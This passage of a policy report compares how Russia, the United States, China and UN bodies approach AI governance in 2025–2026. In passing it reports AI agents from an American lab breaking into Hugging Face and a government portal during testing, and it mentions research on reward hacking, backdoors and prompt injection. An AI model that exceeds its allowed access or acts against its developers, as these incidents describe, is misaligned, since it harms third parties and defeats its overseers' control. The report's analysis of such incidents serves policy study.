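The duty is looser for other private companies. A government may apply the same rules to them or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", a compromise that helped keep the United States in the negotiations. The convention has no court or inspectorate. Parties report to a conference of their own representatives, and each sets up its own oversight.

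Governments that criticise Russia for putting state security first kept broad security exceptions for themselves in the convention. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international human-rights law. An intelligence service's face-recognition system could therefore be exempt from the treaty's procedures, even though it may threaten privacy more than most of the systems they cover.

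The convention still lets a person harmed by an algorithm demand, at least in principle, an explanation and a remedy from the state. Russia's official position gives citizens no such recourse, so sovereign AI addresses only half of what Putin calls "digital totalitarianism".

Russia is outside the convention because the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. From 2019 to 2021 it belonged to the committee that studied whether a treaty was needed, but the committee that negotiated the text began work a few weeks after the expulsion. A state that neither belongs to the Council nor took part in the drafting can join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite it. Ukraine has signed the convention and, if it ratifies, could block an invitation to Russia by itself.

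### The American refusal

The Trump administration objects to the convention's whole approach. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the administration supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complains that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

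In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, offered an alternative at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he asked governments to focus on AI's opportunities rather than on restricting it. He criticised "digital sovereignty", which he described as the belief that a country should build and control every layer of the technology within its own borders. He preferred "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies.

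Trump rejected global AI rules at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day after the Call for Control. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* quotes him as totally rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, he also argued that the United States leads China and must stay ahead, and that the people who warn about AI are the same ones who made false predictions about global warming. He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he wanted the Department of Justice to watch AI closely, so he did not rule out supervision at home.

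The argument about the warnings is weak. A prediction does not become false because someone else made a wrong one, and some of the warnings come from the heads of the companies that build the models. The argument from competition is better, since a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. But it does not apply to a rule that binds the United States and China equally, provided each can verify that the other complies.

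A more convincing reason for the American position, which Trump did not spell out, is that most frontier developers are American. A global regulator would therefore mainly regulate American companies, while most of the governments choosing its policies would have no such companies to lose. Any administration in Washington would hesitate to accept that. In the same debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that the governments with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibilities, and recalled how Cold War rivals came to manage shared dangers. That precedent fits talks between two powers better than a world regulator, and the United States agreed to an AI dialogue with China a few days later.

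#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page voluntary agreement. The name reflects an executive order from the same day that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law permits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

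The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The controls are to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and to keep models from hacking into other systems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a sentence saying it may make sense over time "to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and no single testing method.

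The accord addresses several dangers that Trump had mocked a week before. It overlaps considerably with the Paris Call, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. The main difference is who learns the results. Under the Paris Call, some results go into a public directory and governments share alerts, while under the American accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but his company signed in Paris six weeks later.

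The administration had not softened its position by late November. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* gives the phrase as "any form of robust regulation", which would also rule out strict domestic laws. He probably said the first, which is closer to his speech in New York.

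Trump met Xi and Putin together the same day, the first meeting of its kind. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the declaration promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no time frame. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) lists its other subjects as oil, UN reform and immunity for officials. The list does not include AI, and analysts in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) did not expect the meeting to change the three countries' disputes about AI.

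#### Where Washington and Moscow agree

The American and Russian governments both want to decide for themselves what counts as safe AI, and neither wants an outside body to supervise its developers. In its plan, the US government objects to foreign cultural agendas in international codes. Putin similarly objects to foreign values in the models themselves. Trump's statement in September that "whoever wins AI, WINS" was close to what Putin told schoolchildren in 2017, that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

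Their reasons come from opposite positions in the market. The United States has the leading models and fears that rules would slow it down. Russia is trying to catch up and fears that the United States will cut it off, so it pursues the digital sovereignty that Helberg rejects. If every country followed Helberg's advice, many would run their economies on American technology, the situation that Russian officials most want to avoid. Russia therefore welcomes rules agreed between states at the United Nations, where it has a vote and a veto in the Security Council, while the United States expects such rules to restrain mainly itself. American opposition also makes the Russian position easier to hold, because Russia can call for an agreement among equals with little risk that a demanding one will soon be under negotiation.

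### Whether small groups can write the rules

Critics describe the Western-led forums as clubs of the like-minded that write rules for people who are not represented in them. The membership of the institutes' network supports this criticism, as does the absence of Russia and most African states from the Bletchley Declaration.

A small group does have advantages. Ten institutes can agree on a test far sooner than 193 governments can, and they can tell each other about a dangerous flaw with less fear that someone will exploit it. Few countries build frontier models, so an agreement among them would cover most of the risk. Larger gatherings also tend to produce texts like the New Delhi Declaration, which nearly everyone can sign because it requires so little. The United States has likewise concluded that small groups serve its interests. In November it signed a declaration on sensitive technology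 and supply chains with nine Pax Silica partners, including India, while still refusing global rules.

The case against such groups is that states have little reason to follow rules they did not help to write, and may set up a rival body, as China did with WAICO. Excluding countries on political grounds can also leave out one whose behaviour matters. The Western-led groups are also no longer very like-minded. The United States, which has the most advanced developers, belongs to the testing network but rejects the goal of common rules.

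The history of nuclear exports suggests how a small group can succeed. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. It was the middle of the Cold War and they did not trust each other much, but they controlled most of the trade, so their guidelines had an effect from the start. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members, though some countries still complain that it is a cartel. A comparable group for frontier AI would have to begin with the United States and China, and neither has signed the Call for Control.

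## Which dangers each group of forums puts first

Governments share no single fear about AI, unlike the nuclear suppliers who met in London in the 1970s, who distrusted one another but all feared that more countries would build the bomb. Four texts from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how much governments differ on AI: Putin's Valdai speech, the BRICS leaders' statement from Rio de Janeiro, the agreement that created WAICO, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

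### Four texts side by side

The table counts a danger only where the text connects it with AI. For BRICS, it covers the statement's four principles and the leaders' stated hopes, and for WAICO, the aims and functions its founders announced. The quotations from Putin are translations, and those from the safety report are section titles.

| Danger | Putin at Valdai, October 2026 | BRICS statement, July 2025 | WAICO agreement, July 2026 | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 |
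|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | In part: AI decides from "its own understanding of expediency" | Not among the principles | Not among the aims | "Loss of control" |
| Biological or cyber misuse | Not in the passages on AI | Not among the principles | Not among the aims | "Biological and chemical weapons"; "Cyberattacks" |
| Military escalation | "A question of humanity's survival" | Not among the principles | Not among the aims | No section |
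| Foreign dependence | How states can "ensure sovereignty" | "Digital sovereignty" | Indirectly, through open-source software | No section |
| Imposed values | Algorithms that "someone" has tuned | Not among the principles | Not among the aims | In part: "Influence and manipulation" |
| Inequality | Not in the passages on AI | Fairness is the third principle | AI should be "fair" | No section |
| Job loss | Not in the passages on AI | Not among the principles | Not among the aims | "Labour market impacts" |
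| Remedy | Timely rules; a person takes the final decision | Cooperation through the UN, under national law | Training, common standards, open-source software | None recommended; a review of existing safeguards |

Putin and the scientists worry about largely different dangers. The scientists sort eight risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They report, for example, that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Putin's fears were mostly about war. According to the Kazan newspaper Realnoe Vremya, he called the limits on using AI in security a question of humanity's survival and wanted an unbiased discussion of how states now fight.

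Besides machine errors like the one in the Petrov story, he worried that automation would turn people's deaths into a sort of computer game. Life.ru's *3,5 часа о новом миропорядке, ИИ, Европе и Украине* summarises the point as war becoming "mechanistic routine". Even if the machine works perfectly, the people who use it no longer feel what they are doing, so they have one less reason to stop. The safety report has no section on war, because it is about general-purpose models, and states discuss weapons elsewhere.

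The two do agree on one subject, AI's effect on human thinking, which rarely makes headlines abroad. The scientists' section on risks to human autonomy discusses early evidence that people who rely on AI tools may think less critically and accept a machine's mistakes too readily. Putin said that AI would affect humanity's intellectual level. Пятый канал adds that participants at his earlier meeting in Novosibirsk discussed how to preserve critical thinking when people use AI. Psychologists could study this question together across most political divides, because it involves neither weapons nor trade secrets.

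BRICS and WAICO put inequality first. The safety report's estimates help to explain why: in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, less than a tenth of the population uses AI, while in some countries more than half does. For a health minister in a country with few doctors and hardly any computing power, lack of access to AI is a loss every year, while an engineered virus is a more remote worry, even if it would be far worse.

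#### How much the silences mean

The reasons for leaving out a danger differ between these texts. Putin spoke and answered questions for about three and a half hours, so his omissions reflect the subjects he chose and the questions he was asked. A BRICS statement contains only what every member accepts. WAICO's founders were defining an organisation's tasks and did not need to list dangers. The scientists had a mandate to describe risks but not to recommend policy, which is why the last cell in their column has so little in it.

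The table's entries also depend on which texts it uses. If it used Putin's speech at AI Journey eight weeks later, the entry for cyber misuse would change, because he talked there about a wave of attacks that used AI. Similarly, in September 2025 Chinese standards officials published a framework for AI safety that mentions loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the announced aims of the organisation that China founded ten months later mention neither.

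A "no" in the table is therefore weak evidence that a government doesn't worry about something. A positive entry in a negotiated text is stronger evidence of concern, since several governments had to accept it. Even so, treating the BRICS statement as a programme would be a mistake. According to Realnoe Vremya, Putin told the Valdai audience that groups such as BRICS still had a lot of work to do in defining their functions and the limits of what they can achieve, and that nobody should expect them to build a new world order quickly.

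### Whether Russian discussion ignores loss of control

Putin's speech is some evidence that Russian discussion of AI includes loss of control, although people outside Russia often assume that it is only about power and sovereignty. However, he did not connect his remark about AI deciding for itself with his warning about runaway technology in general. Rossiiskaya gazeta reports that he thought it most important to understand the consequences of how people use the results of progress, including in war, which is a different danger from one that comes from the system itself.

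Putin warned that nuclear escalation may very quickly reach a point where nothing can be changed any more, taking everyone by surprise. Scientists who worry about losing control of AI reason in the same way, arguing that people have to prepare beforehand for a mistake they can't correct afterwards. Putin applied the idea only to governments that answer each other's harsh moves with harsher ones, but it could apply to machines too.

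Russian specialists have gone further than their president. In 2018 Alexey Turchin, a longtime writer on global catastrophes, and the engineer David Denkenberger published a classification of AI disasters, ranging from harmful programs with narrow abilities to a superintelligence that escapes human control. In 2025 Sergey Nikolenko, a computer scientist from St Petersburg, wrote a series of introductions to AI safety for an American company's blog. They cover standard problems of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. One of these problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

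Some Russian laboratories work on related questions without presenting this work as protection against catastrophe. Also in 2025, Andrey Galichin and colleagues, most of them at the Moscow institute AIRI and the technical university Skoltech, searched the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for features that become active when it reasons. Strengthening some of these features made the model reason for longer. Such research could one day show whether a model is pursuing a goal its developers did not give it, but these researchers mainly wanted to understand how reasoning works.

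Russians do write about alignment, but they do so as individuals, often in English and for foreign readers, and little of their writing has reached official policy. The nearest official statements, such as the one on "virtual employees", are about human oversight. Russia's AI law does not require anyone to find out whether a model would resist correction. By contrast, some of China's best-known scientists have signed statements on loss of control and also advise the state.

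### What Russian laboratories and companies test

Technical researchers in AI safety study whether an attacker can make a model fail and whether the model has dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone attack a power grid. Russian researchers concentrate on the first question. To answer the second, evaluators give a model tasks such as breaking into a test network and record how far it gets. Britain's AI Security Institute does a lot of this testing.

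The Institute for System Programming, which Arutyun Avetisyan directs at the Russian Academy of Sciences, has had a research centre for trusted AI since 2021. Its staff study small changes to images or text that cause a model to make mistakes, poisoned training data, and hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when it receives a particular input. They also produce checked versions of Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, two software libraries widely used to build AI. Putin later demanded that Russia develop models without regard to foreign libraries. The institute's approach of checking foreign code for faults is more modest and more practical.

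In 2024 the institute founded a consortium for AI security research with the Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography. Alexander Shoytov, the deputy minister who spoke on the risks of AI with MGIMO's Anna Abramova in September 2026, is also president of the Academy of Cryptography. The consortium works on ways to test AI before state bodies and critical infrastructure depend on it. Its founders specialise in cryptography and secure software, so their first concern is attackers breaking into systems.

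Sberbank has a similar outlook. In 2025 it published a threat model for AI that lists about seventy ways to attack an AI system at different stages of its life, such as stealing the model or corrupting its data. The same year, Yandex's cloud division published a guide to protecting AI agents, which describes the threats to each layer of an agent, from the interface to the data. Yandex also pays outsiders who find technical vulnerabilities in its generative models. Both companies steer their chatbots away from politically sensitive subjects, which fits one meaning of *bezopasnost* but does not affect whether a model could help with a weapon.

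None of these efforts is mainly about dangerous capabilities. The sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to set limits on severe risk included none from Russia. Focusing on other dangers is arguably a sensible use of scarce money. If a Russian model is well behind the best American ones, anyone who wants help with a cyberattack will use a better model, and a bank loses more from a hijacked customer-service agent than from dangerous capabilities its model lacks.

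The defence has weakened as Russian firms have taken up open Chinese models, some of which are much closer to the frontier than anything developed in Russia. A firm that downloads such a model and trains it further may add new abilities or remove safeguards without noticing. Evaluators at the Institute for System Programming have the skills to check for this, but they would mainly need different tests and a reason from the government to run them.

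The Russian work is still indirectly useful against loss of control. Yandex's guide covers attacks in which an agent reads a web page and follows instructions that an attacker put there. People who protect agents from such attacks also learn how to limit what the agents can access. Those limits help when an agent goes wrong without any attacker, as happened in the American laboratories in 2026.

### Russian reactions to the incidents of 2026

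OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face was directly relevant to Russian developers, because Sberbank and Yandex both publish open models on that site. It also gave the Russian government a strong argument for keeping models in Russia, since an American company had lost control of its software and damaged another American company whose servers developers around the world depend on.

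Putin did not make much use of it. The closest he came at Valdai was the remark about AI deciding for itself, which Rossiiskaya gazeta quotes in the singular, as "a case" that has already been recorded. It is doubtful that he meant Hugging Face, although he spoke ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Realnoe Vremya places the remark in a passage on the growing military use of AI, where a machine that decides by itself would more likely be a weapon. Because Russia is at war, he also has more immediate examples to draw on than a failed test in California.

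In November he proposed listing what agents may not do alone and insuring against their mistakes. Whatever prompted them, these proposals were a more practical response to the same kind of problem, and they would apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions. When he discussed attacks, however, he spoke about people who use AI as a weapon. The Call for Control proposes that outside evaluators examine frontier models before release, but he did not propose this for Russian models.

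A list of forbidden actions restricts an agent after a company has put it to work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule for banks and online shops would not have covered them. To prevent such an accident, the government would have to regulate what happens inside the laboratory, which Russia's law hardly does.

### Why the priorities differ

Interests explain a good deal of these priorities, including Russia's fear of being cut off and the wish for access among WAICO's poorer members. Countries pay more attention to disasters if their own or their allies' companies could cause one. China exports models, so it has an interest in keeping quiet about imposed values, since raising the subject would invite questions about the values in its own models. This would explain why Chinese leaders police content strictly at home but don't mention imposed values in their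 speeches in Shanghai.

Access to the best models seems to matter more than distance from the frontier. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control even though neither has the best models, so such countries also worry about dangerous capabilities. British evaluators can test American models before release, and they share methods with colleagues in allied countries. Russian officials learn about the same abilities from company announcements. From Moscow, a warning from OpenAI about its own product may look like advertising, or like an excuse to keep competitors away from the technology.

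The third explanation is political tradition. In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed an agreement on information security. Among the main threats, they listed the use of a dominant position in the information space against other states, and the spread of information that harms a country's political system or its spiritual, moral and cultural environment. The agreement predates both modern AI and the present sanctions on Russia, yet these two threats are almost exactly what Putin described at Valdai as lost sovereignty and algorithms that someone else has tuned.

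Tradition therefore explains the form of Russian fears better than the other two explanations do. Russian officials already had a category for hostile content and put AI into it. They had no category for a system that acts against its own developers, which may be why Putin's remarks on that danger are so brief and hard to interpret. But China signed the same agreement in 2009 and now lists loss of control in a national framework, so such a tradition doesn't prevent a government from adding new dangers. China had its own advanced developers and scientists to bring those dangers to the government's attention.

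Russia may be making a similar change with cyberattacks. Putin left them out of his remarks on AI at Valdai but raised them eight weeks later. Cyber misuse is also on the scientists' list and among the risks that American companies promised to control in the White House accord. Russian security specialists are already trained to discuss it, so the two sides are most likely to compare technical results on this subject, although each suspects the other of carrying out some of the attacks.

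## Who should write the rules: Russia's record in the United Nations talks

Russian officials say that governments should write the rules for AI together at the United Nations, each with an equal voice. In July 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said that only the UN could guarantee equality in the talks and non-interference in states' internal affairs, according to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, so Russia's votes and proposals are better evidence of what it wants. Those votes and proposals go back to 1998, when Russia began to promote the same kind of talks on information security.

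### The information-security model

Russian diplomats use "information security" roughly as Western diplomats use "cybersecurity", although the Russian term also covers hostile content. In 1998 Russia submitted the first UN resolution on the subject, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 53/70. Russia hoped it would lead to limits on information weapons, but the resolution only invited governments to send their views to the Secretary-General.

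For most of the next twenty years, small groups of government experts from 15 to 25 countries held the talks. The 2015 group, which included Russians and Americans, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure. The next group broke up in 2017 without a report, largely because its members disagreed on how existing international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyberattacks.

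Russia then changed its approach and in 2018 proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join. The General Assembly approved it by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States proposed another expert group, which the Assembly approved by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions. Many countries voted for both, so they evidently did not see supporting Russia's proposal as opposing the West. Both groups worked until 2021, and a second open-ended working group then continued the talks alone until 2025.

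Its most practical result is the points-of-contact directory, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical specialist whom other governments can reach after a cyber incident. If a hospital network fails in one country and suspicious traffic seems to come from another, the first government can ask the second about it before assigning blame. Russia promoted the idea, and more than a hundred countries, including Western ones, have joined. No similar directory exists for AI. One would have been useful in July 2026, when an American company's AI agents got into an Australian government portal.

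In July 2025 the working group agreed to hand over to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which also decides by consensus. Russia thus got the forum it wanted, 27 years after its first resolution, but not the binding treaty it has also sought, because Western governments think existing law is enough. Russia now makes the same argument about military AI. Its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council in October 2026 that existing law is enough, according to the regional news site Mosregtoday.

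### Why Moscow prefers open bodies and consensus

Alexander Repkin, a deputy to Nebenzya, gave the official reasons in September 2026. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he said that talks on AI should be inclusive, take place between states and proceed by consensus, because this protects every member's interests and makes the decisions effective. The second reason has some merit, because no UN body can force a large country to follow a rule on AI, so a rule that such a country has rejected would probably not work there.

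Open bodies also suit Russia's diplomatic position. It lost its place in the G8 in 2014 and in the Council of Europe in 2022, but it has a seat in every committee of the General Assembly. Many governments there share its suspicion of Western technology companies, but they do not always side with Moscow, so Russia is safer when decisions require consensus than when they are put to a vote. In March 2022, 141 countries voted to demand that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, and only five, including Russia, voted against.

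Critics say that consensus gives Russia a veto. At the UN, consensus means that no delegation formally objects, so one objection can keep a paragraph out of a text. Negotiators drop whatever any delegation strongly dislikes, so the final text usually requires little of states. In the cyber talks, companies and non-governmental organisations without UN accreditation could likewise take part only if no state objected, and in 2022 Russia kept a number of them out. Ukraine did the same to several Russian organisations.

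Every other country has the same veto, and Western governments used theirs against the Russian cyber treaty. But consensus favours governments that want no change, because a government that wants a new obligation has to persuade all the others. On AI, Russia mainly wants to stay free to set its own requirements, so a deadlock would do it little harm. The exception is access to technology, where Russia wants other countries to change their behaviour.

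### The 2024 resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

The table lists the main General Assembly decisions on civilian AI. The numbers are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Date | Decision | Result | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote | Let it pass |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on building AI skills and infrastructure | No vote | Supported it |
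| September 2024 | Motion to set aside Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future | 143–7–15 | Voted against |
| September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact | No vote | Distanced itself |
| August 2025 | Resolution creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | Joined the consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's forty members | 117–2–2 | Voted for |
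| November 2026 | Russian resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue (in committee) | 79–57–42 | Proposed it |

In 2024 the members agreed on the first two resolutions, neither of which is binding. More than a hundred countries sponsored the American text, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. In it, the members ask governments to close the digital gap between countries and help developing ones benefit from safe AI. The Chinese text was mainly about that help, and 140 countries backed it, according to Vedomosti.

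That September, Russia disagreed with the other members over the Pact for the Future, a broad programme for reforming international cooperation. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, proposed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. On the day the Pact was adopted, Russia proposed an amendment with Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. They wanted the Pact to state that governments direct the UN's work and that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

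The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, asked the Assembly not to consider the amendment. Only the six sponsors and Sudan voted against this request. Russia often says it defends the interests of developing countries, but here African governments led the opposition and neither China nor India voted with Russia.

Russia said its objection was about procedure. Sergey Vershinin, then a deputy foreign minister, complained that the drafters had never held proper negotiations among all the members and had put in what Western governments wanted. Russia then distanced itself from the Pact, including the Compact. It also disliked the role the Compact gives companies and civil society groups in governing digital technology.

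The complaint has some basis, since a few diplomats had written the drafts after consulting the others, and several governments besides Russia were unhappy with parts of the result. But summit texts are often written this way, and most developing countries preferred an imperfect Pact to none. The amendment would have changed little in law, because the UN Charter already bars intervention in domestic matters, but it would have given governments another sentence to quote if a UN body criticised their treatment of people online.

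The dispute therefore does not show that Russia opposed a UN role in AI. Less than a year later, Russia accepted the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. Spanish and Costa Rican diplomats had led months of talks among the member states on the design of the two bodies, so Russia had less reason to object to the procedure. Both bodies are also only advisory.

### The Scientific Panel and the first Global Dialogue

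The Secretary-General chose forty candidates for the Panel, and the General Assembly approved them in a single vote in February 2026. The United States, whose diplomats considered the Panel an overreach by the UN, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia voted in favor, along with China and most of America's European allies, so on this occasion its vote was more consistent with support for the UN than Washington's was.

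The Panel has a Russian member, Andrey Neznamov, who works on the ethics and regulation of AI at Sberbank. He is well placed to explain Russian law to the other members, but the Panel has no Russian scientist who tests frontier models. His independence is open to question because Sberbank has an interest in sovereign AI, although several other members also work for large technology companies.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the Panel, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Panel therefore gives a Russian expert regular contact with him, although Russia has nominated no adviser to the Report.

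The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to the Russian news site News.ru, Alimov said in his speech there that Russia was ready to share its specialists, science and energy to help other countries develop sovereign AI. Energy is probably the most useful part of the offer, because data centres need a lot of electricity and Russia is one of the world's main exporters of nuclear reactors. The offer is also commercial, since a country that buys a reactor usually depends on its supplier for fuel and maintenance for decades.

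To support the offer, Alimov said that the Soviet scientists Alexander Galushkin and Alexey Ivakhnenko had studied machine learning as early as the 1950s. Both were pioneers, but Galushkin was born in 1940 and did his main work later. Ivakhnenko worked in Kyiv, so present-day Russia can claim only part of that tradition.

China also spoke of sovereignty in Geneva. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*). This definition suits a country that exports AI, because buyers can choose Chinese models and still call themselves sovereign. Putin's definition requires a country to control its own models. A small state could meet the Chinese definition quickly, but it would need years and considerable outside help to meet the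 Russian one. Alimov was offering some of that help.

He told Sputnik that Russia had supported the creation of the Dialogue and welcomed its launch, and that AI belonged at the UN rather than in closed formats. A week later Russia signed the agreement on WAICO, which is at least open to any willing government. Reports of his speech mention no offer on safety, such as sharing test results for Russian models or setting up a system for reporting accidents. The Dialogue would have been a good place to make one, because participants don't have to negotiate a text.

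### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. Since its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia has questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject. In its statement that day, published by its Permanent Mission to the UN, Russia said that AI seemed to be at an early stage, that too much about it was unknown, and that the Council was not an obvious place to discuss it.

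The technology soon made this argument harder to defend. In December 2024 the United States called a second meeting. According to the United Nations, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there that AI would at some point match and surpass human intellectual abilities. The United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* records that at the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister said autonomous munitions had been used in his country's recent conflict with India.

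Russia nevertheless called the subject premature for the Council that day. TASS reports that Dmitry Polyanskiy, then Nebenzya's first deputy, also said that a race to develop a poorly understood technology without matching efforts on safety could, like an arms race, endanger humanity's existence. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if such a race could end in disaster, the Council would have reason to discuss it early, before governments have spent so much that none is willing to stop.

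Polyanskiy also said that Western countries were over-represented on the Council and might impose their self-interested approach on everyone else. This objection does not depend on the state of the technology. He preferred the UN's working group on information security and its expert group on autonomous weapons, which are both open to more countries and run by consensus.

#### The meeting of 23 September 2026

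France, which held the Council's presidency, invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio to brief the members. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Amodei asked for common testing standards, international reporting of serious accidents and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* reports that Bengio wanted governments to require a licence for the most advanced systems and to make developers legally liable.

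Repkin's reply for Russia was mainly about where such talks should take place. He repeated the objection about Western influence and added that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats for developing countries to be heard. He thought the Global Mechanism should deal with attacks that use AI, and the expert group in Geneva with weapons. He also criticised the French background paper for presenting AI only in terms of risk. He said Russia accepted that the risks exist and saw human control as the main way to reduce them, with each state deciding for itself what form that control takes. RAPSI's long account of the speech contains no reply to the proposals on testing, licences or accident reports.

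Michael Kratsios, the American speaker and director of the White House science office, opposed any new structure for global governance and said countries should legislate for their own people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as warning that dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not drift toward such a structure. He said governments should develop their own expertise and share good practice. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports him as saying that the United States was already testing new models with the companies that build them.

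Kratsios followed Trump in saying "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Alimov objected to the new term three weeks later in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He saw it as part of an American attempt to dominate the technology and as a departure from the principle that people should control important decisions. The wording matters in negotiations because a mandate to discuss superintelligence might leave out the ordinary systems that most countries use.

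China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a consensus-based system of global governance set up as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency plans, according to CNews. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony and said that technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. China and Russia thus both favor consensus and object to American dominance, but Fu made his proposals in the Council, while Repkin argued that the Council was the wrong place.

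Britain was the most specific about supervising companies. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Ed Miliband's three priorities: rigorous testing, enough access for governments to see what developers are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. He wanted countries to agree on a single set of global principles and standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, called for an international framework and argued that a few companies in a handful of countries should not control AI's development.

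Neither Russia nor the United States wanted the Council to start work on rules, so on this practical point Russia was closer to the United States than to China, Britain or France. But the United States rejects global governance anywhere, while Russia says it would accept it in other UN bodies.

#### How good the Russian objection is

Other countries also doubt that the Council should make technical rules. Greece told the same meeting that the Council should examine how AI affects peace and security without taking over from the bodies responsible for such rules, FrenchWeb reports. The Council's fifteen member governments would be poorly suited to writing a standard for frontier models, because few of them have their own specialists in testing AI.

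The fear that Western countries would impose their approach is less convincing. Of the Council's fifteen members in 2026, six were NATO countries, eight were from Africa, Asia or Latin America, and the other was Russia. A resolution needs nine votes, so the NATO countries could not pass one alone, and Russia can veto any resolution. African countries have far better reason to complain about the Council, because none of them has a veto.

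Repkin's preferred division of the work would also leave gaps. The Global Mechanism deals with what states do in cyberspace, and the Geneva group with autonomous weapons. Neither has a clear mandate for an accident in which a company's model escapes from a test and breaks into foreign computers without government involvement. The Global Dialogue could discuss such a case briefly, but it has no staff to investigate one.

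Russia has not boycotted the meetings and took part in another Council debate on new technology on 24 November 2026. Guterres listed an uncontrolled AI race among the main dangers to peace at that debate, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes* reports that Nebenzya replied in general terms that the UN Charter and existing international law remained as relevant as ever.

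### Russia's own AI resolution

On the same day, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Countries voting for it included Brazil, China and India, according to 72news.ru, and Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to the news site Nakanune. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

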